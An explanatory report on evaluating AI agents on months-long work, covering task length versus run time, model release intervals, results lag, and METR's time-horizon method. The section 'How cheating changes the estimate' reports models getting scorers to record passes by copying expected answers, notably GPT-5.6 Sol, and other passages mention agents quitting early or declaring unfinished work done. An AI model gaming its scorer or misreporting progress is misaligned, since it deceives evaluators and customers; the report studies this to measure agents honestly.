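# Evaluating AI agents on months-long work when new models arrive every few months

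## Task length, run time and release intervals

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it run programs, browse websites, edit files and send messages. It can carry on for many steps without a person approving each one. As agents have become able to finish longer jobs, developers, customers and regulators have begun to ask how an agent would do with a job that lasts months. This is difficult to evaluate, partly because a test of months of work can itself take months, and developers usually release a newer model before it ends.

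### Models, harnesses and agents

A model is a set of weights, the numbers a developer adjusts in training and then freezes. Developers often publish several dated versions, called snapshots, under one name. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. The harness is the software around it: the loop that calls the model again after every action, the tools, the memory, the instructions, and any sub-agents, which are further copies of the model working on parts of the job. The model and harness together make up the agent.

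Usage of the word "agent" varies. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, uses it only for the model and its prompting and treats the rest as harness. The wider sense, which includes the harness, suits evaluation better because the two parts carry out the task together and a change to either can change the result.

*SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, by Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues at Microsoft, gives an idea of how large that change can be. It has 100 tasks in ten simulated web applications, in which an agent must watch for an event and often respond to it, for example by liking a song when one appears whose lyrics mention a certain word. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 in two versions of the same browser agent that differed only in how they waited. One slept for a set number of seconds, while the other compared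 the page with an earlier copy every second and called the model only when something new appeared. On tasks lasting up to 40 minutes, the page-watching agent completed 69 of 100 at a median cost of $0.48, and the sleeping agent completed 56 at a median cost of $4.65. Both used the same model weights, so these results reflect the agent's waiting method as well as GPT-5.4.

### What "a months-long task" can mean

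Task length is the working time a skilled human would need to complete a task. METR, a research group in Berkeley, uses it to estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds with a stated probability. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR's David Rein explains that the skilled human is someone with reasonable expertise in the field who would do such a task in ordinary life. His examples range from a few seconds (guessing from file names which file holds a password) to a few minutes (writing a short script to process a table of data) to about eight hours (repairing a neural network whose internal word representations have been scrambled). Task length does not measure how rare the necessary skill is. Rein prefers this because models can solve olympiad mathematics that very few people can do, yet still struggle with ordinary chores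 that have many steps.

Run time is the calendar time the agent takes. Two agents can have quite different run times on the same task, even though the task length is the same. OpenAI estimates that its model GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with roughly 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These estimates come from simulations of response time.

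"A months-long task" can refer to either task length or run time. Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, counts a month of work as four 40-hour weeks, so a three-month task is 480 hours long. An agent that runs day and night for thirteen weeks runs for 2,184 hours. A person who looks after a small online shop for the same thirteen weeks might work 40 hours in total. Chen and colleagues instead define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires, regardless of how long they take.

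Confusing task length with run time leads to mistakes in both directions. A shop owner could learn little from an agent's one-month time horizon about leaving it in charge for a month, because the shop may need few hours of labour and a lot of patience. And an agent that has run for a month may have done only an afternoon's work.

### Long for people, quick for agents

The clearest recent case of agents shortening a long project is the port of Bun, a widely used tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in the programming language Zig and wanted it in Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept occurring in Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that agents ported 535,496 lines of code in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code thoroughly would have needed about a year.

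He spent about three hours working out with the model how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, had agents record the result in a guide, and tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448. In each working group, one copy of the model wrote code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 copies ran at once. The first complete version did not compile. After some reorganisation, the compiler listed around 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the writing at about two days and the compiler errors at about 12 hours, which leaves most of the 11 days for getting the program to pass its tests.

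The task length was three engineers working for a year, which is 36 person-months, or 5,760 hours by Lee's count. The run time was 264 hours. If all 64 copies had worked without a break, they would have put in about 16,900 hours in total, so much of the gain may have come from working in parallel. The copies could do this because the job could be divided by file, and because Bun already had a test suite with more than a million individual checks that did not depend on the program's language, so an agent could find out within minutes or hours whether it had gone wrong.

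There are several reasons to be cautious about generalizing from this case to other months-long work. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, and the model was a pre-release version of Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5. Nobody timed engineers doing the same port, so the one-year estimate is an informed guess. Sumner watched the agents for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when they went astray. The port cost about $165,000 at list prices and introduced 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and then did not), all since fixed. It is also a success that its author chose to write up, and similar attempts that failed are less likely to become public.

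Not all programming shrinks this way, either. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes MirrorCode, a test in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch and may work on their own for weeks. The best model so far scores 56%.

### Work that nobody can hurry

Other jobs take months because the worker has to wait for something they cannot speed up. A wheat trial needs a growing season. A shopkeeper who changes a price has to wait for customers before knowing whether the change helped, and an analyst watching a market for a certain event has to wait for it to happen. Maldaner and colleagues give the example of concert tickets, which an agent cannot make go on sale sooner by reloading the page.

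A rough formula separates the two kinds of delay. Let W be the human working time along the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another, s the speed of the agent relative to a person, and D the waiting that no worker can shorten. Then

run time = W / s + D

If W is 480 hours and the agent works 20 times as fast as a person, the job takes 24 hours with no outside waiting. Adding 60 days of waiting for customers or crops brings the total to 61 days, and doubling the agent's speed then saves half a day. The Bun port had almost no D beyond the time its tests took to run. Many projects involve both work and outside waiting, such as a new product that an agent can build in a week and then has to sell for a year.

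Faster models shorten tests of work that can be compressed into less time. However, a test of running a shop for six months still takes six months, unless the evaluator replaces the customers with a simulation.

### How often the models change

The release interval is the time between one model and the next that would replace it, which depends on who is choosing the replacement. For a customer who will switch to whichever model is best, it is the time until any company releases a better one. Epoch AI tracks the leading model with its Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. From February 2024 through June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest in that period, at 98 days.

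The lead has kept changing. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra first on the same index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. The lead changed even faster on a second index this autumn. On 27 October, the model-testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 in front with 58. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 65 and overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, so the lead changed at least twice in about three weeks.

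A customer tied to one supplier waits somewhat longer. The release dates that Epoch AI lists give these gaps for two well-known series, leaving out small and specialised versions:

| Model | Release date | Days since predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 111 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
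| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |

The median interval between releases is 73 days, a little over ten weeks. OpenAI's latest release followed a similar interval. GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers in early September 2026, and Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, dates its successor to 17 November, about eleven weeks later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the new Astra as the company's model for the hardest projects, the kind of work a long test would cover.

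A new leader can score only very slightly higher than the previous one, though. GPT-5's lead ended after 61 days when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, which scores 150.48 on Epoch AI's index against 150.00 for GPT-5. The uncertainty on each score is about nine points wide. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader and notes that several models would have led for longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. It also refits the index from time to time, which can shift old scores slightly.

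In a separate analysis, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best score would rise by about two points during one seven-week tenure, which an evaluator could reasonably ignore. Over six months it would rise by about seven points, nearly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro.

### What months demand that hours do not

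Length alone makes work harder because there are more steps at which an agent can fail. Months of work can also require abilities that a task of a few hours barely tests.

Most obviously, an agent doing months-long work has to keep state. In week ten, it must know what it decided in week two, and why. Chen and colleagues separate three properties that people often confuse: how many steps a task needs, how much text a model can take in at once, and whether the system keeps information from one session to the next. A model that can take in a very large amount of text at once may still keep nothing between sessions. They also list typical failures of long runs, including losing track of an earlier decision, drifting away from the goal, and declaring a half-finished job done.

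Noticing when to act matters most in tasks where little happens for long stretches. In 20 of the 100 tasks in the Microsoft experiment, the event the agent was watching for never happened, and the agent passed only if it was still watching at the end. GPT-5.4 with the sleeping tool passed 70% of these tasks in the ten-minute version, compared with at least 95% for every other combination of model and tool. The logs show it giving up early and reporting that it had found nothing.

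The goal of a task may also change along the way. Lee points out that this can happen in real workplaces, where tasks depend on other tasks and other people, and where colleagues may disagree at the end about whether someone did the job well. An agent that finishes in June, having faithfully followed its instructions from January, may have done the wrong thing. The evaluator also has to decide which version of the goal to score.

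Old mistakes can also cause problems later in a project. During the Bun port, an agent set a limit in the code to a temporary value and left a comment that a later phase would supply the proper one, but it never did. The temporary value cut the number of file names the program could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and Sumner reports that real projects ran into the limit. The fault was easy to fix once someone had traced it, but in a project lasting months, a lot of other work may depend on an error by the time it is found.

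Slow feedback limits how much an agent can learn. The porting agents got a list of errors every time they compiled. An agent that needs four weeks of sales to judge each pricing policy it tries gets about six results in half a year, and holidays, competitors and chance make each result harder to interpret.

### Three questions an evaluator may be asked

"Can AI do months of work?" contains at least three questions, and they need different evidence.

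One question is whether a given model is capable of doing the task. Evaluators testing this can fairly use a good harness and several attempts, and a single well-documented success is strong evidence. The Bun port, for example, shows that Claude Fable 5 could do a port of that size with an expert watching and a thorough test suite.

Whether a given agent can do the task dependably is a much stricter question, and one port by one engineer provides almost no evidence about it. Answering it requires repeated runs of one model in one harness, with the amount of supervision it would really have. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time and the attempts are independent, it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 17% chance of succeeding in all five. The first figure can be enough for someone who wants a proof of concept, but someone handing over the accounts of five branches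 should look at the second.

The remaining question is what the best current systems can do, which governments and investors tend to want to know. Those systems change with every important release. Rojas reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beats GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. If that is right, an estimate of what such work costs with the best system, based on GPT-6 Astra, was more than three times too high after eleven weeks.

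The same test can therefore be out of date for one purpose and still useful for another. A three-month trial of GPT-6 Astra that started in early September 2026 would end in early December, about two weeks after the model's successor came out. The results would no longer describe the best system available, but they would still show what GPT-6 Astra can do. A company that kept using the same agent could also still learn from repeated runs how far to rely on it.

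## Working out whether a result will arrive in time

A three-month trial of an agent takes longer than three months because someone also has to build the task, find out how well skilled people do on it, obtain the model, check the agent's work and publish the findings. The results lag is the time from a model's first use to the publication of an evaluation result about it. An evaluator can estimate this lag before spending any money, and choose a different test if the result would arrive after the decision it should inform.

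### Adding up the stages

The estimate includes the time needed to build the tasks, measure human baselines (skilled people's attempts at the same tasks), get access to the model, run the agent, score its work and publish the result. When stages run in parallel, only the longest counts. Work finished before the model's first use does not count.

Suppose an evaluator wants to test an agent on a task that would take a person 480 working hours, and allows 13 weeks for the run. The durations below are invented for illustration, except the human baseline, which takes one person 12 working weeks.

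| Stage | Work begins when the model appears | Task and baseline ready beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Building the task | 8 weeks | 0 |
| Human baseline | 12 weeks | 0 |
| Access and set-up | 1 week | 1 week |
| Running the agent | 13 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Scoring | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Writing and publication | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Total | 41 weeks | 21 weeks |

Running the human baseline at the same time as the agent would cut the first total to 29 weeks, but the evaluator may then discover only at the end that the task takes people twice as long as intended.

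With short tasks, running them can be the quickest stage of an evaluation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with the group's latest measurements, describes how its staff test a model. They first connect the model to a harness and try it on a small practice set, fixing failures that have nothing to do with its ability. They then run every task in the main set six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. These should take about a day, but staff often have to restart because the software breaks or a task needs repair. Afterwards they search the runs for cheating, with software and by hand, and reviewers correct the scores. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

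In a months-long test, the agent's run takes up most of the schedule. A fault that forces a restart in week ten delays the result by ten weeks, unless the team has saved a checkpoint from which the agent can continue.

METR's log of updates shows how long publication takes in practice. Combined with Epoch AI's release dates, it gives these lags for five models in the Claude Opus and GPT-5 series:

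| Model | Released | Time horizon posted | Days after release | Days left before successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 6 August 2025 | 1 | 110 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 | 48 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 36 | 13 |

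The median is 25 days. Since the procedure takes at least a week, METR must have started evaluating Claude Opus 4.1 before its release. METR's result for GPT-5.4 came out less than two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

Some results never come. METR warns that it may skip some releases because its capacity is limited, and its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. The five lags in the table come only from models that METR chose to measure and finished measuring, so an evaluator who planned around their median would be too optimistic.

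### What goes out of date

A result about a frozen model stays true of that model in the harness the evaluator used, but as evidence about the best systems available it loses value with every better model. The doubling time gives a rough measure of how much. Let H be the time horizon of the best model when the test begins, L the results lag and D the doubling time. (D no longer stands for outside waiting, as it did in the formula for run time.) If growth continues at the same rate, the best model's horizon on the day of publication is H × 2^(L/D). Dividing by H leaves

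ageing factor = 2^(L/D)

In recent measurements, the length of task that the best systems can complete with a given chance of success has doubled about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of about 1.5 over a lag of two months, 3.2 over six months, and 10 over twelve months. In the invented plan above, the factor is about 6.1 for the 41-week lag and 2.5 for the 21-week lag. A factor of 3.2 does not mean that the best systems are 3.2 times as likely to succeed at the task in the test. If the tested model was already behind the leader when the test began, the gap is larger than these factors.

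An evaluator can also use the formula to find the longest acceptable lag. The factor stays below a limit A if the lag is shorter than D × log₂(A), which is 3.6 months for a limit of 2 and about nine weeks for a limit of 1.5. A test that runs for six months can't meet either limit, however quickly the evaluator writes up the results.

The calculation depends heavily on D, which comes mostly from software tasks that a program can check. METR reports similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different absolute horizons. This gives some support for using the factor elsewhere, because it depends only on the growth rate. But METR also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole, and nobody has established a doubling time for running a shop or managing a building project.

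Even within software, the doubling time D depends on the period measured. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025), cite a rise in the 50% time horizon from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. A threefold rise in seven months is one doubling about every 4.4 months. At that rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2.6 instead of 3.2 over a six-month lag, and 6.6 instead of 10 over a twelve-month lag, so the choice of D matters more the later the result arrives.

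Counting leaders is a cruder check that needs no doubling time. Models hold the lead for a median of seven weeks, so a 26-week test outlasts about 3.7 leading models. Some new leaders will be too small an improvement to matter, like GPT-5 Pro, which led GPT-5 only narrowly. The count shows how often a customer might want to switch models, but the ageing factor is a better guide to how much they would gain by switching.

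Task sets go out of date too, which limits how far ahead an evaluator can prepare. The tasks behind METR's first time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR introduced a larger set with longer tasks in January 2026, but by the end of February it already considered that set nearly saturated, meaning that the best models passed almost everything in it. In March it evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and it posted the result on 8 May, between five and ten weeks later. The same day, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Someone who builds tasks six months ahead should therefore make the hardest ones about three times as long as those needed to test today's best agent.

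### Starting now or waiting for a faster agent

If later agents work faster, an evaluator may finish a long job sooner by starting it later. Let W now be the number of months the job would take with today's agent, and suppose that speed doubles every D months. Someone who waits w months and then starts with the newest agent finishes after

finish time = w + W × 2^(−w/D)

Each day of waiting adds a day to the first term and takes something off the second. Waiting pays as long as it takes off more than it adds. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best wait:

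w = (D / ln 2) × ln(W × ln 2 / D)

Waiting helps only if W is larger than D/ln 2. With D = 3.6 months, that threshold is 5.2 months, and a shorter job will finish soonest if it starts at once. For a nine-month job, the best wait is about 2.9 months. The run then takes 5.2 months and ends about 8.05 months from now, a little under one month sooner than if it had started immediately.

Another advantage of waiting is that the result will be about a newer model. If we count only the run, the lag falls from 9 months to 5.2, and the ageing factor from about 5.7 to 2.7. But the evaluator will have no evidence for almost three months, which may be unacceptable if people are already using the current agent.

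*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), by the astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, works out when to start a long calculation if the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. A calculation that would take less than 26 months should start immediately. For one that would take 41.2 months, it is best to wait a year and buy a new computer, and the calculation will then finish 3.25 months sooner than if it had started immediately. The paper is partly a joke (according to a footnote, it took two days to write), but the algebra is sound. *Simulations* (2012), a paper on computer simulation, uses the same rule with a time constant of 2.17 years, or 26 months, and notes that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

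*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) later applied this argument to AI training. It considered a developer who must finish training a model by a fixed deadline and wants as much computation as possible for the money. Starting earlier allows a longer run but on worse hardware. If hardware improves at a continuous rate g, the best length for the run is 1/g, which equals D/ln 2. With hardware progress alone, the longest sensible run was about 3.6 years. Including better algorithms cut the limit to 1.2 years, and including growing budgets as well cut it to about six and a half months. Epoch AI has since updated the estimate with faster algorithmic progress and puts the limit at 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2.

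The main reason not to apply this rule mechanically to agents is that their time horizon can double without their speed doubling. An agent that can complete longer tasks may be no quicker at the ones it could already do. METR does not publish exact running times, because they vary greatly with the harness and the company serving the model. OpenAI's simulated times for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra suggest that speed can rise a lot from one model to the next, but two models on one benchmark are not enough to establish a doubling time.

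A wrong guess about D can also delay the result. If speed doubles every seven months, the threshold is 10.1 months, so the nine-month job should start today. Someone who waited 2.9 months because they believed D was 3.6 months would finish after about 9.6 months in total, or 11.9 months if speed didn't improve at all.

The rule also applies only to work that an agent can speed up. If an agent spends six months of a nine-month shop trial waiting for customers, only the other three months count towards W. That is below the threshold, so the trial should begin at once.

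Being able to hand unfinished work to a newer agent removes most of the remaining reason to wait. Suppose the nine-month job begins today and a new agent takes over after 2.9 months. At today's speed, a little over six months of work would remain. The new agent is about 1.7 times as fast and needs 3.5 months, so the job ends after about 6.4 months. If the new agent had to discard all the earlier work, it would finish no later than if the job had waited for it, though the first agent's running costs would be lost. Sevilla and colleagues get a similar result for training. When a developer can add new hardware during a run, growing budgets are no longer a reason to delay, and the limit on run length from hardware and budgets together rises from 9.1 months to 3.6 years.

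Changing models halfway through a run suits a customer who wants the job done, but it is less suitable for an evaluator because the result doesn't cleanly measure either model.

### An eight-week trial and its eight-month lag

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners in a biology laboratory, and shows what can take up time in such a study. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. Over 39 four-hour sessions, they worked without human guidance on tasks that model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the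 77 people with language models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.759).

The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. The trial took 57 days, and everything after it took 180. Halving the later work would have brought publication forward by three months, compared with four weeks for halving the trial. By the time the paper came out, Claude Opus 4, one of the models the participants used from the start, had been on the market for about nine months, and Anthropic had released three successors.

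The models also changed during the trial. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August, with about two weeks left, and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, with four days left. The result is therefore an average over a changing set of models, mostly the older ones, and does not measure the effect of GPT-5 alone.

The trial also had too few successes to measure the models' effect reliably. When planning it, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group would complete the core tasks. Because so few participants in either group succeeded, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They suggest larger pilots or longer trials, either of which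 could add to the lag.

They also warn against using the results to estimate the worst that leading systems could do, partly because specialised biology tools have improved and novices will get better at using models. The findings are still good evidence about beginners with mid-2025 models. A new team could shorten the first stages of a repeat by using the same tasks and scoring rules and planning its sample around the success rates from this trial.

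### When people will not give up the new tools

METR's studies of software developers had a different problem. In the first, using data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers recorded how long their own tasks took, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. Tasks with AI took 19% longer, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The result was published quickly, and Fortune (2025) was reporting it by 20 July.

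METR began a second study with newer tools in August 2025, but announced in February 2026 that its data were unreliable (METR, 2026). The ten developers returning from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less, but both intervals included no change. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Some developers also could not say how long a task took because they worked on something else while an agent ran.

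Because of these gaps, the data probably omits the largest savings, so METR thinks the true speed-up was greater than its estimates. After six months, the second study provided only very weak evidence of how much had changed. The original finding still stands for those developers with early-2025 tools. The design stopped working because the new tools changed which developers would join and which tasks they would submit. METR's planned alternatives include shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay, and fixed tasks that developers cannot choose.

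A survey is much faster but harder to trust. In May 2026, METR (2026) reported that survey respondents estimated AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. They gave the first estimate from memory, and METR's timed experiment from that period had found that developers worked more slowly with AI. Both findings can be right, because the survey measured value rather than speed and the groups were different. Still, METR doubts the size of the estimates, and the lowest came from its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between what developers believed and what the experiment measured.

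### Updates between annual reports

Reports that summarise research for governments add their own delay to that of the studies they use. The International AI Safety Report, backed by more than 30 countries, first appeared in January 2025 as an annual review. By October, Bengio and his colleagues had decided that one edition a year was too slow. Since the start of the year, leading systems' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, had risen from about 5% to about 25%. In the foreword to the first Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), Bengio wrote that significant changes can happen within months, "sometimes weeks".

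That update covered only new capabilities and what they meant for certain risks. A second update, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Second key update*, 2025). The full second edition came out on 3 February 2026 (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). The longest gap between publications was about nine months, and the next two were roughly six and ten weeks.

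More frequent summaries help only once there are results to summarise. The biology trial ended before either update appeared, but its paper is dated 15 days after the second edition. Bengio and colleagues note that effects on productivity take time to appear, and that researchers then need time to collect and analyse the data.

### Use before release

Counting from a model's public release can make a lag look shorter than it is, because developers may use a model inside the company, or give it to selected customers, before anyone else can test it. The port of Bun, for example, was done with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.6 to a limited group of "trusted partners" before releasing it to the public on 9 July 2026, at the request of the US government, which wanted time for assessments of the model's capabilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*).

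METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. People may therefore be relying on a model before METR publishes a time horizon for it, even if METR has already measured it.

Developers' own use of AI suggests that the period of internal use before a model's release could matter. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, cites Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of its researchers, though others at METR disagree. Anthropic's figure does not show how much of the code came from unreleased models. To work out the full lag, an outside evaluator has to ask the developer when internal use began. Without that date, the evaluator can give only a minimum.

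## Measuring task length in human working time

The doubling times in the ageing calculation come from a method that METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A time horizon is measured in hours of human work, which most people find easier to interpret than a benchmark score. But someone has to find out how long each task takes a person, which becomes very expensive when the tasks take months.

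### From timed people to a success curve

METR starts with a collection of tasks, each with written instructions and a program that marks the answer pass or fail. The collection it released in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), has 228 tasks. Most are software work, such as writing a function or training a classifier.

METR then recruits software engineers to attempt the tasks and times them. Each task usually gets about four attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data. METR keeps only the successful attempts and takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives a single slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. For three successful attempts of two, four and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is about 4.7. For 29% of the tasks, METR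 had no valid timings, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead.

Next, the model attempts every task several times (METR now uses six runs). Each run counts only as a pass or a fail, so how long the agent takes doesn't affect its time horizon.

METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. Let t be the human time for a task and p the chance that the model completes it. Then

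ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

A more capable model has a higher α, and β measures how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, the step from one hour to two is the same size as the step from ten hours to twenty.

When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). When p is 80%, the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, which gives

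80% horizon = 50% horizon × 2^(−1.39/β)

The formula is not specific to software. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits the same curve to mathematical programming puzzles.

METR sorts the 228 tasks into 79 families of similar tasks and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so nine related tasks count as much as three unrelated ones. To estimate the uncertainty, it draws families, tasks and runs at random from its data, allowing repeats, and refits the curve. It does this many times and reports the range that contains most of the results.

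### A small worked fit

Suppose a model attempts five tasks six times each, with these invented results:

| Human time | Passes out of six |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 6 |
| 16 minutes | 5 |
| 64 minutes | 3 |
| 256 minutes | 1 |
| 1,024 minutes | 0 |

The values of α and β that make these results most probable are about 5.81 and 0.97. The 50% horizon is therefore 64 minutes, and the 80% horizon is about 24 minutes.

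Real curves can be much flatter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's original estimates for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These differ by a factor of almost 11, compared with 2.7 in the invented example. The larger factor implies a β of about 0.41. With a curve that flat, the model must have failed a fair number of short tasks and passed some long ones, so task length explains only part of its success.

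A 50% horizon of five hours is no reason to trust an agent with an afternoon of unsupervised work. If the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 held at higher success rates, its 95% horizon would be under two minutes. METR's data cannot support such a precise estimate, because the ends of the curve depend heavily on its assumed shape.

### How cheating changes the estimate

A model cheats when it gets the scoring program to record a pass without doing the task as intended, for instance by finding the expected answers and copying them. When METR's staff find such runs, they have to decide how to score them.

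In the invented example, suppose the model cheated in two of the runs on 256-minute tasks and two of the runs on 1,024-minute tasks, and the table counts all four as failures. Dropping those runs raises the 50% horizon from 64 to about 70 minutes, and counting them as passes raises it to about 208 minutes. How the evaluator scores four of the 30 runs can more than triple the estimate because those runs are on the longest tasks, where the model has few other passes.

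METR had this problem on a much larger scale with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating. It did not consider these figures robust.

The best way to count runs in which the model cheats depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A customer who needs honest work should count them as failures, because a faked result is of no use to them. Someone estimating what the model could do without cheating may prefer to drop those runs, but this can bias the estimate if the model cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard. Counting cheating as success makes sense only for measuring how well the model can get past the scorer.

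### Where the January 2026 tasks ran out

The fit needs both tasks the model usually passes and tasks it usually fails. With too few failures on long tasks, many different curves fit the data about equally well.

Few tasks in TH1.1 are long enough. METR reports that only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and that it measured human times for only five of those. The other 26 have estimated times. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the longest tasks take about 30 hours, less than one working week.

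Lee describes the effect on METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The central estimate was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving little to set an upper limit. The top of the interval is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, which is over a year of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. METR's David Rein wrote of the result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

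Adding long tasks does help. When METR moved from its first suite to TH1.1, it increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But changing the tasks also moved the estimates themselves (all times in minutes):

| Model | 50% horizon, first suite | 50% horizon, TH1.1 | TH1.1 interval |
|---|---|---|---|
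| GPT-4 (March 2023 snapshot) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

The older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. For a six-month lag, this change alone raises the ageing factor from 2.15 to 2.63. METR attributes the change in doubling time to a slightly different distribution of difficulty in the new tasks. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, but METR gives no interval for either figure. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models because it had not run them on the new tasks.

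METR also changed the software that runs its agents. On the original tasks, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 with the new software, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. METR thinks most of the overall change in its estimates came from the tasks and from chance. Still, evaluators should expect the same model's horizon to differ somewhat between set-ups.

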